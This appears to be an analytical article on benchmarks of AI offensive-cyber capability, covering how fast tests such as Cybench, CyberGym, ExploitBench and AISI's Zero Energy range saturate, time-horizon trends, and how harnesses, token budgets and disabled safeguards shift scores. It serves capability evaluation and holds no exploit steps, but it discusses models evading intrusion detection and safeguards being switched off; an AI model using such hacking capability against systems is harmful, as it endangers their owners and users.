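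Outsiders can't repeat any of these results. Sandbox Bench and Zero Energy are private, FrontierCyber's targets include flaws that nobody should publish yet, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which ordinary researchers can't obtain. The best available check is agreement between separate evaluators. Irregular, OpenAI and AISI used different targets, and all three found GPT-6 Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's result is the strongest evidence because AISI is a government evaluator independent of the developer, though it didn't notice a fault in its own range until the models had used it.

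## How long each benchmark lasted, and whether the measures agree

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it "the first time we used it", according to a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Cybench had lasted about 18 months.

The table shows the months from a benchmark's publication to the release of the first model known to reach a given score. The numbers in brackets count from the release of the first model known to score above 10%. They are minimums, because an older, untested model might also have scored above 10%. "Ceiling" means that the best score was 100%, that evaluators had declared saturation, or that scores had stopped rising. A cell is empty where no comparable score exists.

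| Benchmark | Published | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Months to 50% | Months to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2023 | | 95% | | under 24 |
| XBOW's web set | July 2024 | 85% | 89% | 0 | |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | 100% | 13 (15) | 18 (20) |
| AutoPenBench | 2024 | 21% | | | |
| CVE-Bench | March 2025 | 8% | 90% | under 11 | 11 |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | 17.9% | 85.6% | 5 (9) | |
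| BountyBench, Detect | 2025 | 12.5% | | | |
| PACEbench | 2025 | 24% | | | |
| SCONE-bench | December 2025 | at most 51% | 100% | up to 4 | 4 |
| EVMbench, Exploit | February 2026 | 72.2% | | 0 | |
| ExploitGym | spring 2026 | 17.5% | 42.4% | not yet | not yet |
| ExploitBench, running code | spring 2026 | 44% | 100% | under 4 (5) | under 4 (5) |
| FrontierCyber | June 2026 | | 38% | not yet | not yet |
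| Zero Energy | December 2026 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Several of these scores need qualifying. The 100% on Cybench covers 35 of its 40 tasks, and the 90% on CVE-Bench covers 34 of 40. ExploitGym's two scores come from runs with different limits. SCONE-bench's launch figure combines the results of ten models, so no single model can have done better. Epoch AI inferred the benchmark's 100% from Anthropic's remark that Mythos Preview had exploited every vulnerability tested, but the tests may not have covered all 405 contracts.

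Some of the latest scores may already be out of date. Most of the highest scores in the table come from GPT-6 Astra or older models, and OpenAI says its two newer GPT-6.2 models are the most capable it has released for cybersecurity (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The lifespans in the last column fall from 18 months to 11, then 4, then none, partly because the table stops in December 2026. A benchmark published in spring 2026 can't have lasted 18 months by then, so it either has a short lifespan or has no entry yet. ExploitGym and FrontierCyber could still last longer than Cybench. The rows for BountyBench's Detect task and PACEbench are empty because nobody seems to have run the leading 2026 models on them, so those tests may be nearly saturated or far from it.

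CyberGym has no ceiling date because its highest achievable score is disputed. Models passed 80% about 10 months after publication. Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum because it found that about 5% of the bugs have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, close to the 4% implied by Wang and colleagues' own check. But it suspects the true maximum is lower. The instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must use the described bug, and Anthropic reports that leading models can crash the program over 95% of the time if any bug counts. If Epoch AI is right, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated CyberGym by April 2026. The companies' claims of more than 90% in August, if true, are evidence that the maximum is not much below 95%.

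Private tests have no publication date, but one of them, OpenAI's CTF set, shows a similar pace. Epoch AI describes it as a filtered subset of NYU CTF Bench and says OpenAI changed the setup before testing GPT-5. The rise in scores from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November therefore happened under one setup, and OpenAI declared the set saturated five months later.

### Why the starting score matters

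Measuring how long a benchmark lasted from its publication date leaves out any earlier time when models could already solve part of it. Models took 15 months from publication to pass 80% on Cybench and 10 months on CyberGym. Counting from the first known score above 10%, they took 17 and 14 months, so the gap between the two benchmarks shrinks from five months to three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already solve about 12% of CyberGym when Anthropic released the model in February 2025, four months before the benchmark appeared.

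A simple model shows the size of the effect. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a score of 50% is odds of 1 and a score of 90% is odds of 9. Suppose the odds double every T months. Then

months until 90% = T × log₂(9 / odds at launch)

If T is 3.5 months, a benchmark that starts at 1% lasts 34 months. One that starts at 17.5%, as Cybench did, lasts 19 months, and one that starts at 72%, as EVMbench's Exploit task did, lasts about six months.

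Real progress is less regular than this. The best Cybench score took 15 months to rise from 17.5% to 60% and only five more to reach 93%. The odds of solving a task therefore doubled about every five months at first and in under two months later. Larger token budgets probably explain some of the speed-up.

Benchmark builders still have a good reason to publish tests that models can partly solve. If every model scores zero, the test can't rank them, and nobody can be sure the tasks work. A score of zero also doesn't reliably predict how long the test will last. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, solved it in every run it completed. Zero Energy is one network with one goal, and a suite of 200 targets of varying difficulty would probably have shown some scores in between.

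The time taken to build a test also shortens its useful life. GPT-6 Astra, which could solve Zero Energy, was released in September 2026, about three months before AISI published its results. If models improve substantially every few months, slow publication does this even to a well-judged test.

Some people in the industry think that public benchmarks saturate even faster than the table implies. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, claims in the same article that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that the company considered such benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. The published scores don't support him. The best CyberGym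 score at that time was 51%, and the best on BountyBench's Detect task was 12.5%. Armadin used additional training and human expertise, so its agents may have been well ahead of the public ones, but Armadin sells AI attack testing, and Axios gives no scores.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

A time horizon avoids some of these problems by pooling tasks of different lengths to measure how long a task a model can handle. The AI Security Institute estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

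Studies of this kind usually fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, a is the model's strength on short tasks, and b is how quickly its performance falls each time task length doubles. A hypothetical model that succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of eight hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours. Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable.

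In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. At that rate, tasks would get almost six times as long each year, compared with about 2.8 times at the older rate. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above both trends. If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the 4.7-month trend at its September 2025 release, the trend would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth when AISI removed the token cap.

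The suite can no longer measure such models, because its longest task takes 12 hours. To find b, an evaluator must see a model start failing as tasks get longer. If it never fails, a curve that drops just after 12 hours fits the results as well as one that drops after several weeks. The bottom of the range is uncertain too. By Wilson's formula, six successes on six tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, which is below the 80% threshold. AISI also has few human timings for those six tasks. Mythos Preview was almost certainly far above the trend, but how far is uncertain.

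AISI says it can't tell whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Two other estimates are close to its doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI calculates that the time horizons METR measures on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. A separate cyber study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

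Lyptus put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about three hours at a 50% success rate, so the figure is not directly comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. According to Epoch AI, Lyptus also ran InterCode-CTF as part of this work. A saturated suite of short tasks is still useful for estimating time horizons, because the curve used for the estimate needs results from tasks that models nearly always solve.

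The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, argues that the latest models fit long-term trends and aren't a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved largely correct. This is weak evidence about cyber skills because the benchmark doesn't test them. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so near the top even a very large jump in ability could have added only a few points. AISI's cyber trend is more relevant, but AISI had to revise it within three months, and the next two models didn't fit the revised trend.

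The Jakarta Post reports that in December, after the Zero Energy results, AISI said there was no evidence the acceleration would slow down. That is true, but AISI's time-horizon suite had been at its limit since May, so it was unlikely to show a slowdown among the leading models.

### Epoch AI's combined index and the dispute over Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It adapted its general index of AI capabilities, which gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. These scores are chosen to best reproduce the known results, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The method requires the maximum possible score for each benchmark. Epoch AI used 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym, whose developers had told it privately that 60% to 70% of the bugs could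 be exploited with the defences off.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the distance between the two models is uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges, which earlier models had not saturated.

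Many people had nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, partly because some results came from a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests were nearly saturated. AISI's first results, from April, came from the early version, which completed as many runs of The Last Ones as GPT-5.5. People who called the models equal were therefore often right about the version whose results they had seen. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April completed twice as many runs.

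CyberGym shows the effect of saturation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about a point apart on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce bugs, but far apart on ExploitBench, which tests whether they can exploit them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on one at most. ExploitBench came out only after the argument had started.

Saturation can't explain every close result, though. ExploitGym was far from saturated, yet Mythos Preview's lead there was modest, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel. Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits is well supported for browser engines, the only software ExploitBench covers. For other software, the evidence also favors Mythos Preview but is much weaker.

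The index also provides little information about finding vulnerabilities, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that in June. Epoch AI looked at public records instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for partners offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may reflect how much people searched. When curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is also among the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find.

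Anthropic's private test on open-source software is somewhat more direct, because the model must find a flaw and trigger it. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. This improvement is smaller than the one ExploitBench shows for exploits.

### Fast and slow measures

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are useful for comparing measures because evaluators ran both on many of the same tests. Percentage-point changes are hard to compare between easy and hard tests, so the last column gives the factor by which the odds of success rose.

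| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 times |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | 51% | 52% | none |
| FrontierCyber, Elite challenges | 0% | 0% | none |

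On the Zero Energy range, the same two models went from no success to complete success. Taken alone, that result would suggest that Astra had transformed AI hacking, but the evasion results showed no apparent change.

ExploitGym scores rose more slowly partly because the maximum achievable score is below 100%. If only 65% of the tasks are possible, Sol solved 47% of the possible ones and Astra 65%, so Astra's odds of solving a possible task were 2.1 times Sol's. Astra would need to solve more than three-quarters of the possible tasks to score 50% on the full benchmark. Even after this correction, ExploitGym scores rose less than scores on the tests of longer attacks. One likely reason is that ExploitGym requires the agent to use a particular bug, however awkward, while an agent attacking a network or a phone can look for something easier.

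The results on the Elite challenges and the evasion score are weak evidence of a limit, because Irregular used only a few challenges for each. But nothing in the results suggests that Astra avoids detection better than its predecessor, and most of the tests with the fastest gains had nobody watching for an intruder.

Measures of similar skills can also rank the same models differently. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones of any model AISI had tested by then, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. On CyScenarioBench, which also consists of long attacks on simulated networks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Sol 27%. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI in June that scores from different companies were comparable, although Sol's score came after that. Sol also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, despite its lead on The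 Last Ones.

Estimates of how far openly downloadable models lag behind the frontier also vary with the measure. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. The Decoder reports that the lag had since fallen to 4 or 5 months on AISI's narrow tasks but was about 7 months on its ranges. AISI gives the ranges less weight because there are fewer of them.

The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, combined several cyber benchmarks and placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the two Opus models less than three months apart, so the two governments' results are fairly close. They differ about as much as AISI's own two measures do.

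### Harnesses, budgets and safeguards

Much of the disagreement comes from how evaluators ran the tests. A weak harness at launch makes a benchmark look harder than it is. GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to 79 on InterCode-CTF with no change to the model, so part of the apparent rapid progress after publication may be people learning to use existing models. Weak harnesses also mean that some models passed the 10% mark earlier than the records show, and that the bracketed lifespans in the first table are too short.

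Later scores also depend on the setup. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym rose from 13.4% to 26% when OpenAI ran it without the two-hour limit. Anthropic reported a score of 67% for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym in one system card, but Epoch AI uses 74%, which matches a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. Both differences are larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

Token budgets can determine whether a test looks saturated. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. AISI's cap for measuring time horizons is 2.5 million. Under that cap, the model would very probably have failed, and Zero Energy would have looked unsaturated. Raising the cap partway through a trend would also produce a jump that had nothing to do with the models.

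Most results in Epoch AI's index count a single attempt, but SCONE-bench allows 8, OpenAI's CTF set allows 12, and OpenAI's ranges allow 16. The index can account for this if everyone runs a given benchmark the same way, because more attempts just make that benchmark easier, but it can't correct for a company that gives its own model a better harness than its competitors used.

A model's score depends partly on whether its safeguards are on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions. Evaluators have to do this to measure what a model can do, because the final score counts a refusal as a failure. But comparing one company's model without safeguards to another's public version would mostly measure the safeguards. That may have happened when OpenAI tested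 Claude Opus 5 on SRE-Bench.

The most reliable comparisons are between models that one evaluator ran in the same setup, such as Irregular's tests of Sol and Astra or AISI's tests of three models on Zero Energy. Even then, the setup may suit one model better than another. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley found that their reminders to keep working helped GPT-5.5 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro.
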